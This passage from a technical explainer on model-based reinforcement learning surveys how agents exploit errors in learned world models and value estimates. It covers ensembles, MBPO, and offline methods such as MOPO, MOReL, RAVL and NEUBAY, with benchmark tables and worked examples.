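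The main weakness of the remedy is that, although the controller never trained in the real game, Ha and Schmidhuber had to test agents there to find the best temperature, 1.15. If they had relied only on scores from the simulation, they would have picked 0.10, which produced the worst agent in the table. Someone training a robot this way would need enough safe real-world trials to compare several settings.

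All the temperature results come from one simple game, which an agent can also learn without a simulation. *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* reports an average score of 1125 ± 589 for an agent trained directly in the real game, about the same as Ha and Schmidhuber's best. The released world-model agent was also brittle. Its average score fell from 959 to 243 when the walls of the room were higher.

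The training data were fixed as well. Ha and Schmidhuber say that random play was enough only because their tasks were relatively simple. For harder ones, they propose letting the trained controller collect new recordings, retraining the model on them and repeating the process. That might also have dealt with the fireball trick. A controller that tried it in the real game would have been hit, and the recording would have shown the model what really happens. (Later agents that train in imagination do collect new experience as they learn.)

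## Simulated robots and ensembles of models

Agents for robot control already followed the cycle that Ha and Schmidhuber proposed for harder tasks, collecting new data with each improved policy and refitting the world model. The usual test tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where a one-legged Hopper, a Half Cheetah or a four-legged Ant earns reward mainly for moving forward. A "real" step here means a step in MuJoCo, which stands in for the real world.

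Researchers compare these agents with *model-free* ones, which learn from real experience alone. Model-free agents often end up with better policies but need far more steps to learn them.

### PILCO and model bias

Roboticists knew the problem as *model bias*. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) cites warnings about it from 1997 and explains why ordinary safeguards against overfitting, such as checking the model on held-out recordings, are not enough. Those safeguards work if the model is later used on the same kinds of states it was trained on. But optimization pushes a policy towards states with little data, where the model may overestimate how well the policy performs.

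PILCO, which Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen introduced in 2011, accounts for its model's uncertainty when training a policy. The model is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that predicts a bell curve instead of a single value. The curve is narrow near the training data and wide far from it. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016) describes the procedure.

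1. The model predicts a bell curve for the next state.
2. PILCO uses the whole curve as the input for the following step, so uncertainty carries forward along the rollout. It approximates each result by another bell curve.
3. It calculates the expected total cost (the opposite of reward) and adjusts the policy to reduce it.
4. The robot runs the new policy, and PILCO refits the model with the new data.

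A policy that leads into unfamiliar states therefore gets full credit only if most of the possible outcomes are good. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) reports that PILCO learned at least ten times faster than earlier methods. In *On Policy Learning Robust to Irreversible Events* (2019), a robot hand trained with PILCO learned to manipulate objects in at most 11 real attempts.

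Gaussian processes work best on small problems. They often assume that a system changes smoothly, whereas a robot's motion changes abruptly when a foot hits the ground. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* that a Gaussian-process method was slightly better than their own at balancing a pole on a cart, but too slow to run on their three harder tasks. Neural networks can handle those tasks, although a single network does not reliably become less certain in unfamiliar states.

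### ME-TRPO: practising on several models

Kurutach and colleagues first showed how a model made of a single network fails. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, predicted return rose during each round of policy training while real return fell. This widening gap suggests that the policy was exploiting the model's errors.

Their method, ME-TRPO, replaces the single network with an *ensemble* of networks. These train on the same data, but with different random initial weights and in a different order. At every imagined step, the program picks one network at random to predict the next state. If one of five networks wrongly predicts a burst of speed, the policy benefits from that error on only about a fifth of the steps.

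The ensemble also determines when to stop updating the policy. After every five updates, the program calculates the policy's predicted return in each member. It continues as long as the return has improved in more than 70% of them, or at least four out of five. When too few improve, the program allows a limited number of further updates in case the policy recovers, then uses it to collect new real data.

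ME-TRPO performed as well as model-free methods on tasks of 100 or 200 steps while using about a hundredth of the data. Performance kept improving as Kurutach and colleagues increased the ensemble from one model to 5, 10 and 20.

Performance also depends on how the members' predictions are combined. When the program used their mean or median as the next state, performance on Half Cheetah declined late in training. A likely reason is that the average of five fixed networks is itself a fixed model, with its own errors for a policy to exploit. Picking a member at random makes those errors harder to rely on, much as a higher temperature did in the Doom simulation.

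### PETS: planning with probabilistic networks

Chua and colleagues used an ensemble to search for actions instead of to train a policy. Their method, PETS, plans with CEM and replans after every action. Each of its five networks outputs a bell curve for the next state. Training penalizes a network for the squared error divided by the curve's variance, plus the logarithm of that variance. A wider curve therefore lowers the penalty when the next state is unpredictable, but raises it when the network could have predicted the state well.

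To make the networks differ, PETS trains each on its own *bootstrap* sample. From N recorded steps, it draws N at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some steps appear several times and about 37% not at all.

PETS scores a candidate plan by making 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and assigning each to a network. At every imagined step, it draws the particle's next state from that network's bell curve. (In another version, particles switch networks at random on each step.) The plan's score is the average of the 20 particles' total rewards.

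On Half Cheetah, PETS needed 1/8 as much data as Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and 1/125 as much as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), both model-free methods. It reached PPO's final performance in fewer than 100 trials on all four test tasks.

Chua and colleagues also tested simpler models. The ensemble of probabilistic networks did best on every task except pole balancing. Overall, a single probabilistic network came second, an ensemble of networks that output single values came third, and a single network of that kind came last. So representing both kinds of uncertainty helped. But the comparison measures real performance, which better predictions could improve even if the planner never exploited an error.

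### What disagreement measures

Separately trained networks agree near their data because training pushes them all towards the same recorded outcomes. Far from the data, there are no recorded outcomes to push them together, and their predictions depend on their starting weights and the details of training. The predictions therefore tend to diverge, like curves that pass through the same few points but bend differently beyond them.

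The spread of their predictions therefore estimates epistemic uncertainty. In PETS, one can calculate it by averaging each network's particles and taking the variance of the five averages. The variance among a single network's particles estimates aleatoric uncertainty.

Suppose five networks predict the returns of two plans for Half Cheetah.

| Plan | Predictions | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
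| Familiar gait | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.06 |
| Untried leap | 1, 3, 6, 2, 8 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

PETS chooses the leap because it scores plans by their average and doesn't penalize disagreement between the models. Subtracting one standard deviation would reduce the leap's score to 1.4 and reverse the choice. Uncertainty penalties in methods for fixed datasets work in roughly this way.

Averaging can act like a penalty on disagreement among the networks on some tasks. If the reward is highest at one exact position, a wide spread of predicted positions lowers the average reward. But if the reward is forward speed, an overestimate by one network cancels an equal underestimate by another, so the spread doesn't change the average.

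Averaging does help, because the networks' errors partly cancel. In the earlier example of 1,000 worthless plans, averaging five estimates with independent errors would reduce the winner's apparent value from 3.24 to 1.45. But if half of the error variance is common to all the networks, averaging five estimates reduces the apparent value only to 2.5, and adding more networks can't bring it below about 2.3.

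Disagreement doesn't reveal errors that every network in an ensemble shares. The networks usually have the same design, inputs and data, so they can easily make the same mistake. Five networks in a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, may all mistake a mirror for a doorway. A missing input also affects every network. Kurutach and colleagues left contact forces out of the state, so every network had to predict the Hopper's landings without that information.

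Chua and colleagues warn that the bell curve from a single probabilistic network has an arbitrary width for inputs unlike the training data, so the width doesn't show how reliable the prediction is.

### MBPO: short rollouts from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), which limits how far a policy can get from real data. Earlier methods often started imagined rollouts at the beginning of the task, so the model had to predict everything that followed. MBPO instead starts each rollout from a state chosen at random from the agent's stored real experience and predicts only the next k steps under the current policy.

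MBPO uses an ensemble of seven probabilistic networks and picks one at random for each prediction. For every real step, it generates 400 *branched rollouts* and makes 20 to 40 policy updates with SAC. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that the rollouts start from the same stored experience that trains the model, so this experience also determines where the model is accurate. The paper adapts MBPO's rollouts according to where the model seems trustworthy.

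Janner and colleagues also derived a bound on how much worse than predicted a policy can do. For full-length rollouts, it is

real return ≥ predicted return − C,

C = 2γ·r_max·(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4·r_max·ε_π/(1 − γ).

Here r_max is the largest possible reward per step, and ε_m is the model's average error in the states that the data-collecting policy visits, taken at the time step where that average is largest. The quantity ε_π measures how far the new policy has moved from the one that collected the data. Both ε_m and ε_π are *total variation distances*, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If training raises predicted return by more than C, real return must rise too.

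In practice, C is often too large to be useful. With a discount factor of 0.99, a maximum reward of 1 and a model error of only 0.01, C is 198 even if the policy has not changed. No policy can earn more than 100 in total, so the guarantee is uninformative. C is this large because its first term includes the square of the effective horizon.

For branched rollouts, the amount to subtract simplifies to

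2·r_max·[γᵏ·ε_π/(1 − γ)² + k·ε_m′/(1 − γ)],

where ε_m′ is the model's error in the states that the *current* policy visits. The first term is the cost of starting from states that an older policy chose, and it shrinks as rollouts get longer. The second is the cost of relying on the model, and it grows with every imagined step. Going from k to k + 1 steps improves the bound only if ε_m′ < γᵏ·ε_π. Even a single imagined step is therefore worthwhile only if the model's error is smaller than the change in policy.

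Nobody knows ε_m′ in advance. In the worst case, it is ε_m + 2ε_π, which always exceeds ε_π, so the best rollout length would be zero. To get a more realistic estimate, Janner and colleagues trained a model on data from one policy and tested it on later policies. The error grew as the policies moved further from the original one, but more slowly when the model had more training data. If the measured error is low enough, short rollouts are better than none.

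MBPO learned much faster than model-free methods. On Ant, it did as well after 300,000 steps as SAC did after 3 million. SAC with more updates per step but no model learned only slightly faster than standard SAC, so the model-generated data helped.

On Hopper, the best schedule gradually lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15, but single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were fairly accurate but produced worse policies, and at 500 steps the errors prevented effective learning.

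Janner and colleagues then tested for exploitation by comparing a trained Hopper policy's returns in the model with its returns in the real environment, and found them highly correlated. In their other tasks, where the models were not always as accurate, predicted returns tended to be lower than real ones. They conclude that a policy trained on short enough rollouts may not exploit the model at all.

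That is encouraging, but a negative return gap doesn't rule out exploitation, because a model that underestimates every policy can still rank a bad one above a good one. The Hopper comparison covers only the policy that training produced, so it doesn't show how the model would have ranked the alternatives.

### Failures on a second benchmark

MBPO's results came from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test tasks. DeepMind Control Suite has similar robots and the same physics engine, but different physical parameters, rewards and rules for ending an attempt. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) ran MBPO on both collections with single-step rollouts and identical settings. MBPO outperformed SAC on six Gym tasks. On 15 DeepMind tasks, it sometimes matched SAC and sometimes learned more slowly, and on six of them it never improved on a random policy.

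MBPO without imagined data is SAC, and SAC learned those six tasks, so the imagined data must have caused the failure. Aligned Latent Models, a method with a different kind of policy and a latent-state model, failed in the same way on the same six tasks and also recovered without its imagined data.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured the error of MBPO's models as a percentage of the size of the true values. The error settled well below 25% on the Gym tasks and above 25% on the six DeepMind tasks. On DeepMind's Hopper tasks it exceeded 100%, which is worse than predicting zero for everything. The models made these errors on the agent's own stored experience, so starting from real states offered little protection.

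This failure need not involve exploitation, since a policy can fail to learn from nonsense without exploiting any particular error. But it limits what MBPO's exploitation test can show, because that test looked at the kind of task where the model was good. The result also doesn't mean that imagined training fails in general. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil note that DreamerV3, a later agent that learns in imagination, has state-of-the-art data efficiency on DeepMind Control.

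Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott (2024) also reported exploitation in *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning*. They built a world model with two levels, in which one step at the upper level covers several steps at the lower. An upper agent sets goals, and a lower agent tries to reach them. The system worked but did not beat ordinary methods, and they identified exploitation of the upper-level model as a central obstacle.

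### Learning from failure

An agent that keeps collecting data can correct its model's errors by exploiting them, because it then collects data that shows where the model is wrong. If the Hopper's model wrongly predicts that leaning far forward makes it faster, the policy learns to lean, the Hopper falls over, and the refitted model predicts the fall. A hit in the real game might have corrected the Doom model in the same way.

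An experiment by Kurutach and colleagues suggests that some of these failures are useful. They tried using the policy's real performance to decide when to end each round of training, which should catch exploitation as soon as it does harm. They explain that this was not the best rule because it was too cautious, so the agent explored too little and its model was poorly trained.

Collecting new data corrects overestimates better than underestimates. An agent tries a plan that its model overrates and sees the actual result, but it may never try a plan that the model underrates. The model must also be able to learn from the new data. MBPO kept collecting experience on the DeepMind Hopper tasks, but its predictions remained bad.

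The larger problem is that the agent has to fail first. A simulated Hopper starts its next attempt upright and undamaged, but a robot hand that drops a glass cannot try again with the same glass. Researchers have adapted PILCO to settings where failure does lasting harm, and *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) does the same for PETS. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) cites a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and kept driving, dragging the person along. There is no sign that the car exploited this modelling failure, but repeating such accidents would not be an acceptable way to collect training data.

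### RENEW: repairing a model from preferences

Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose asking people to correct the model before the agent acts on it. A person compares two short trajectories generated by the model and picks the more physically realistic one. Most people could not demonstrate how to control a robot, but they can easily spot the error when the model predicts that a robot will pass through a wall.

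The wording of the question matters. In their example, one imagined route through a maze reaches the goal in three steps by cutting through a wall, and another takes seven steps along the corridors. A person asked which route is *better* might choose the shortcut and reinforce the error.

To learn from the answers, the method first calculates ℓ(σ), the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives to each transition in a stretch σ. It then treats the probability that a person prefers σ₀ to σ₁ as

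1/(1 + exp(ℓ(σ₁) − ℓ(σ₀))).

Training makes the actual answers more probable under the model, which raises the probability of realistic transitions relative to unrealistic ones. In the experiments, each stretch was a single transition.

A yes-or-no answer carries little information about a whole world model. When training a model from scratch on four small puzzle games, the method needed a million answers to match or beat a model trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts with a pretrained model and concentrates the questions where an ensemble of three networks disagrees most. After each round of training, it measures the disagreement again and chooses new questions.

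Bhamidipaty and colleagues ran their main repair test in mazes. They trained each network on 500 recorded transitions, then gave each repair method 1,600 answers. The table shows the percentage of transitions the model predicted correctly.

| Maze size | Before repair | Questions spread evenly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
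| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

RENEW did best at every maze size, but in the two larger mazes its lead over evenly spread questions was within the uncertainty of the results.

The comparison also indirectly tests ensemble disagreement, because choosing questions by disagreement should help only if disagreement indicates where the model is wrong. It clearly helped on some puzzles. With 100,000 answers, RENEW's error on a sliding-tile puzzle was 0.21, compared with 0.42 for evenly spread questions. On Sokoban, a box-pushing game, evenly spread questions raised the pretrained model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW reduced it to 0.026.

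RENEW did less well on two simple control tasks with continuous states, Mountain Car and Acrobot. When the model received the most training updates, evenly spread questions worked better on both tasks. On Acrobot they left an error of 15.1, compared with 18.6 for RENEW. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that even coverage was enough for such small tasks, and that disagreement is a noisier guide to error when states are continuous. RENEW did better on Acrobot when the same number of answers produced far fewer updates. Robot locomotion also has continuous states, so agreement between models may not be reliable evidence of accuracy there either.

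In these experiments, a program with access to the true dynamics, instead of people, gave the answers without mistakes. People's answers would be noisier. The repair tests measured prediction error and disagreement, but not whether an agent planning with the repaired model earned a higher real return.

RENEW can also miss errors that all the networks in its ensemble share. It rarely requests human input on states where their predictions agree, so if they all treat a mirror as a doorway, a person who would recognize the mistake at once may never see it.

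## Offline learning and pessimism about the model

RENEW has people repair the model before the agent acts on it. Researchers more often leave the errors in place and discourage the agent from relying on predictions that may be wrong. Most of this work is in *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot try actions out during training. Hospitals and carmakers, for example, have treatment records and driving logs but cannot let a half-trained policy experiment on patients or in traffic.

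An agent trained on a fixed dataset can't learn from its failures the way an online agent can. If an online Hopper agent leans too far forward, it falls over and refits its model to the new data. An offline agent leans only in rollouts generated by the model, which predicts high reward every time, so further training reinforces the behavior. No new observation contradicts the model until someone deploys the policy.

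Many offline methods without a world model take the cautious approach of staying close to the recorded behaviour. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, object that this behaviour may be mediocre or come from a different task. A world model can predict the results of actions that nobody took. In their tests, the model-based method MBPO did much better than the model-free SAC on two offline tasks, although neither was designed for a fixed dataset. They wanted to keep the ability to predict untried actions but penalise the agent for using the model where it is unreliable.

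### MOPO's penalized reward

Their argument starts by measuring how much a wrong prediction matters. Let V(s) be the real return that a policy earns from state s onwards. For a state s and action a, define

G(s, a) = average V(s′) if the model P̂ chooses the next state s′ − average V(s′) if the real environment P chooses it.

G is zero if the model gets only a robot's shadow wrong, because the shadow doesn't affect later rewards, but G is large if the model predicts a burst of speed where the robot would really fall.

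To connect G to the return gap, imagine a series of hybrid runs. In run j, the model supplies the first j transitions and the real environment supplies the rest. Run 0 earns the real return, and as j grows, the result approaches the predicted return. Runs j and j + 1 differ only in what supplies one transition, so their average returns differ by γʲ⁺¹ times the average G at that point. Adding up all these differences gives

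predicted return − real return = average of Σ γᵗ⁺¹·G(sₜ, aₜ),

where the average is over imagined rollouts. An agent that subtracted γG from every imagined reward would therefore predict its real return exactly.

It can't do this, because G depends on V, which nobody knows. But G has a limit. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, V lies between 0 and r_max/(1 − γ), and G cannot exceed r_max/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between the model's prediction and the truth. (Yu and colleagues also allow negative rewards, with a distance defined to be twice as large.) Let u(s, a) be any number at least as large as that distance. Then

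real return ≥ average of Σ γᵗ·[r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ·u(sₜ, aₜ)], with λ = γ·r_max/(1 − γ).

The right-hand side is the return in the model when the reward is r − λu instead of r. MOPO trains a policy to maximize this penalized return. The penalty is at least as large as anything the policy gains by exploiting errors in the model, so the policy's penalized return never exceeds its real return.

The same reasoning gives a limit on how much the agent loses by being cautious. A policy's penalized return is at least its real return minus 2λ times the total discounted uncertainty along its imagined rollouts. The factor is 2 because the model may underestimate the policy's return by as much as λ times that total, and the penalty subtracts the same amount. If the model is accurate wherever the data-collecting policy goes, the best policy under the penalty can't be much worse than the data-collecting policy.

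All of this depends on u being a true upper limit on the model's error. Yu and colleagues assume such a limit in their proof but use a heuristic in practice. They train an ensemble of probabilistic networks and set u to the largest standard deviation that any of them predicts. This standard deviation comes from one network's predicted distribution, not from the disagreement between networks. Chua and colleagues had warned that it can take arbitrary values far from the data.

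The λ in the proof is also too large to use. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, λ is 99, so an uncertainty of 0.01 cancels almost all of the maximum reward for a step. Researchers therefore tune λ by experiment, but the guarantee no longer holds with a smaller value.

### Halting, lowered values and a hostile model

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), published at about the same time, uses a stricter design. It classifies every state-action pair as known or unknown. A pair is known if the designers can guarantee that the model's error there, again in total variation distance, is at most α. When a policy reaches an unknown pair, the model sends it to an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. With a κ of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, these rewards add up to a discounted total of about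 −100. The policy therefore can't exploit whatever the model would have predicted beyond that point.

Kidambi and colleagues prove that this pessimistic model overrates any policy by at most

2·R_max·d₀/(1 − γ) + 2γ·R_max·α/(1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest reward in either direction and d₀ is the error in the predicted starting states. For α = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the second term is 198, so the bound is as uninformative as MBPO's.

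The result in the other direction is more useful. Apart from those two terms, pessimism can underestimate a policy's value by at most 2·R_max/(1 − γ) times the average of γᵀ, where T is the first step at which the policy does something unknown in the real environment. With the same numbers, the underestimate could be up to 73 points for a policy that first does something unknown at step 100, but only up to 1.3 if that happens at step 500. So the recordings only have to cover most of what a good policy would do within its effective horizon.

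*A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that, in practice, MOReL treats a state-action pair as unknown when the predictions of any two networks in an ensemble differ by more than a threshold. Yu and colleagues argue that their softer penalty is better in this respect because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) found that the HALT state doesn't appear in MOReL's released code. The code also uses a very different penalty from the one in the MOReL paper, and that paper doesn't list the threshold among its settings. MOReL's published scores are therefore weaker evidence for the HALT state than they seem. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a milder version,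 which ends a rollout when it enters unfamiliar states and gives no further reward. This deters an agent only if it expected positive reward from continuing. In a task where every step gives a small negative reward, ending early would be attractive.

Both MOPO and MOReL need a measure of uncertainty. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) consider such measures unreliable for deep networks, and their method, *COMBO*, does without them. During training, it lowers the *Q-values* of actions in imagined rollouts that the recordings don't support. An action's Q-value is the agent's estimate of the return from taking that action now and following its policy afterwards. The policy favours actions with high Q-values, so lowering these values moves it back towards supported actions. The designers still have to decide how much to lower the values, and Yu, Kumar and colleagues say they have no way of choosing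 settings from the data alone that would work for every dataset.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, build pessimism into the model itself. Training alternates between two opponents. The policy changes to increase its predicted return, and the model changes to reduce it while still fitting the recordings. Where the recordings settle what happens next, the model has little room to move. Elsewhere it can learn to predict bad outcomes, which removes the kind of flattering error a policy would exploit. (Agents that plan for the worst case also appear in the theory of exploitation.)

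### Early scores on D4RL

Researchers compared these methods mainly on D4RL, a collection of offline datasets released in 2020. Its most widely used part covers three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. Each has four datasets. "Random" comes from a random policy and "medium" from a partly trained one. "Medium-replay" contains the experience that an agent stored on its way to the medium level, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert behaviour. The score is

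100 × (return − random policy's return)/(expert's return − random policy's return),

so 0 means no better than random and 100 means as good as the expert. Researchers train on the recordings alone and then run the finished policy in the real simulator.

Kidambi and colleagues reported that MOReL had the best results in 12 of the 20 combinations of robot and dataset they tested, compared with 5 for the best earlier method. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists scores for the other three methods and for simple imitation of the recordings.

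| Dataset | Imitation | MOPO | COMBO | RAMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 3.7 | 31.7 | 17.9 | 25.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 54.1 | 62.8 | 97.2 | 87.0 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 16.6 | 103.5 | 89.5 | 99.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 53.9 | 81.6 | 111.1 | 88.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 90.1 | 112.9 | 103.3 | 56.7 |
| Average of all 12 datasets | 36.5 | 70.3 | 66.8 | 67.7 |

On average, all three methods score at least 30 points more than imitation, and the differences between them are small. But MOPO did worse on Hopper with expert recordings than with a learner's mixed experience, and RAMBO fell well below imitation on Walker2d. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) describes how MOPO often fails to reach expert level even when the dataset contains expert behaviour, though it should only improve on the recorded behaviour if its uncertainty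 is well calibrated and λ is suitable.

### Two plans and one coefficient

A small example shows how much depends on λ. Suppose five models score two plans.

| Plan | Predicted returns | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0, 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.06 |
| B | 9, 2, 5, 1, 8 | 5.0 | 3.16 |

As with the Half Cheetah's untried leap, the uncertain plan has the higher average, but subtracting one standard deviation reverses the choice. The scores for several values of λ follow.

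| λ | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 5.00 | B |
| 0.2 | 3.99 | 4.37 | B |
| 0.5 | 3.97 | 3.42 | A |
| 1 | 3.94 | 1.84 | A |
| 2 | 3.87 | −1.32 | A |

The choice changes at a λ of about 0.32. (The real methods apply their corrections to single steps or actions, not to whole plans, but face the same trade-off.)

The recordings don't show which side of 0.32 is right. All five models may fit them equally well and disagree only because plan B leads to situations the recordings don't cover. Caution loses the agent 4 points if B is really worth 8, and gains it 3 if B is worth 1. The designers could estimate how often plans like B do worse than predicted by trying some, but the offline setting rules that out. They could test the models on held-out recordings to see whether the spread matches the error, but only near the recorded behaviour, so the test wouldn't cover B.

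The best λ also depends on the agent's task. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several policies trained offline, ranging from one that maximized predicted return to one that minimized uncertainty. The most pessimistic policy earned the highest return on the task that produced the recordings, but the most optimistic one did best when the researchers changed the robot's dynamics and rewards.

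Their method, HiP3, keeps a pool of such policies and waits to choose among them until the agent can act in the real environment. It then picks a policy at each step based on the current state and continues to train it. After 100,000 real steps, HiP3 averaged 88.6 on the original tasks and 77.3 on the altered ones. MBPO, which started from scratch with the same number of real steps, scored 71.9 and 59.4. HiP3 removes the need to choose a single λ, provided that real trials are possible.

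### What happens when the model is perfect

If MOPO and its relatives work by protecting the policy from model errors, a better model should help them, and a perfect one should make the penalty unnecessary. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and keeping the rest of the training procedure the same. Their scores for the learned model come from MOBILE, a strong later method that penalizes uncertainty. Under the true dynamics, the uncertainty is zero, so the penalties vanish and MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE become the same basic procedure. The table also includes RAVL, the remedy proposed by Sims and colleagues.

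| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Average of 9 datasets | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

Removing every error from the model ruined most of the Hopper and Walker2d policies. HalfCheetah suffered much less.

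Sims and colleagues trace the collapse to the way these methods estimate values. Like MBPO, they start short rollouts from recorded states, and they train the Q-values with the update

Q(s, a) ← r + γ·Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would take there. The estimate for one step therefore borrows from the estimate for the next. This works if training eventually corrects the borrowed estimate too.

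But some states appear only at the end of a rollout. Suppose a corridor has cells numbered from 0, all recorded actions were taken in cell 0, and rollouts start there and last three steps. No cell contains a reward, so every true value is 0. The agent can reach cell 3 only on its final step, so it never tries an action from there, and no update corrects that cell's estimated value. If the untrained network assigns cell 3 a value of 50, training with a discount factor of 0.9 raises cell 2 to 45, cell 1 to 40.5 and cell 0 to about 36.

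Sims and colleagues call cell 3 an *edge-of-reach* state, a state that some policy can reach at the last step of a rollout but none can reach sooner. The policy makes the problem worse by choosing the actions with the highest Q-values, which lead towards whichever edge states the network happens to overrate. Neural networks also generalize, so raising the value of cell 2 will probably raise the value of cell 3 too, which then raises the next target for cell 2.

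In the robot experiments, the Q-values grew past 10 billion. For those values to be accurate, the policy would have to earn a reward of about 100 million per step. It earned less than 10, and the learned model wasn't inflating that reward. For Hopper with medium-replay data, the average reward per step was 2.37 in the model and 2.44 under the true dynamics. The policy was therefore exploiting the value estimates, another learned part of the agent, rather than finding inflated rewards in the world model. It did so through the same selection for overestimates that underlies the optimizer's curse.

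To confirm the cause, Sims and colleagues built a simple two-dimensional world in which an action moves the agent. Rollouts lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30. Performance improved at first, but after about 25 rounds of training the policy began heading for places it had never observed, and eventually ignored the reward altogether. The agent learned successfully when the researchers supplied correct values for the edge-of-reach states alone, which were only 0.4% of the states it encountered.

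### RAVL's remedy

RAVL, short for Reach-Aware Value Learning, trains an ensemble of N value networks, usually 10. The target for each network is

r + γ × (the lowest of the N estimates of Q(s′, a′)).

In states that training covers, the networks learn similar values, so taking the lowest estimate changes little. At the edge of reach, training does not make their values agree, so the lowest estimate is usually well below the average. RAVL is pessimistic about values instead of the model's predictions, so it still works when the model is perfect. With learned models, it averages 77.3 on the 12 D4RL datasets, a little below MOBILE's 80.0.

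Sims and colleagues conclude that the earlier penalties worked largely by accident. Uncertainty tends to be high far from the recordings, where most edge-of-reach states lie, so penalizing uncertainty also suppresses those states. The measured correlation between MOPO's penalty and RAVL's is only moderate, from 0.27 to 0.49 on three datasets. But the collapse under true dynamics shows that the penalties did more than correct model errors.

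The experiment's result may not hold for every method. COMBO lowers values directly, and nothing in its design removes that correction when the model is perfect. The collapse also depends on short rollouts, and *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes the claim that MOReL doesn't need severely shortened ones.

The result also does not show that model exploitation is rare in general. Sims and colleagues say that models for the main offline benchmarks are highly accurate, but Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found much larger errors on similar robots in the DeepMind collection. On DeepMind tasks with camera images as input, Sims and colleagues got better results when they kept a penalty for model uncertainty alongside RAVL.

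### Averaging over plausible models

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether an agent should be pessimistic. They point out that a pessimistic agent never finds out whether an unfamiliar action is good, even when it is acting in the real environment. They propose training the agent for the best average return over all the models that fit the recordings, and giving it a memory so it can learn which model best matches that environment.

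Their simplest test has two slot machines. The recorded player used only the first, which pays out half the time, so the data contain no information about the second. An agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty plays the first machine for all 100 rounds. Their agent briefly tries the second and then stays with whichever seems better. It does slightly worse than the penalized agent if the second machine is bad and much better if it is good.

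The same thing happens with plans A and B if the agent can act ten times. Suppose one of the five models is right about B, each model is equally likely to be the right one, and A is always worth 4.

- Choosing A every time earns 40.
- Choosing B every time earns 50 on average.
- Trying B once, then keeping it only if it earned more than 4, earns 59 on average and 37 at worst.

The third strategy gives up at most 3 points compared with A, in return for an average gain of 19.

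Applying this to robots brings back inflated values, since nothing penalizes unfamiliar actions any more. Ni and colleagues solve this with long rollouts. After H imagined steps, the target for a Q-value is the sum of the discounted imagined rewards plus γᴴ times the estimated value of the last state. With a discount factor of 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 95% after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and 8% after 256. Overestimating the last state's value therefore matters much less in a long rollout. However, the agent also relies more on the model's rewards, and model errors have longer to accumulate.

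Their method, NEUBAY, has several features that limit this accumulation:

- It trains 100 models and uses one of them throughout each rollout. MBPO instead picks a network at random for every step.
- It ends a rollout when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recordings. MOReL also stops at unfamiliar states, but it punishes the agent for getting there. NEUBAY uses its ordinary value estimate for the last state.
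- It rescales the numbers inside each network, a technique called layer normalization, which limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. Without this, predictions for HalfCheetah began to diverge after about 10 steps.

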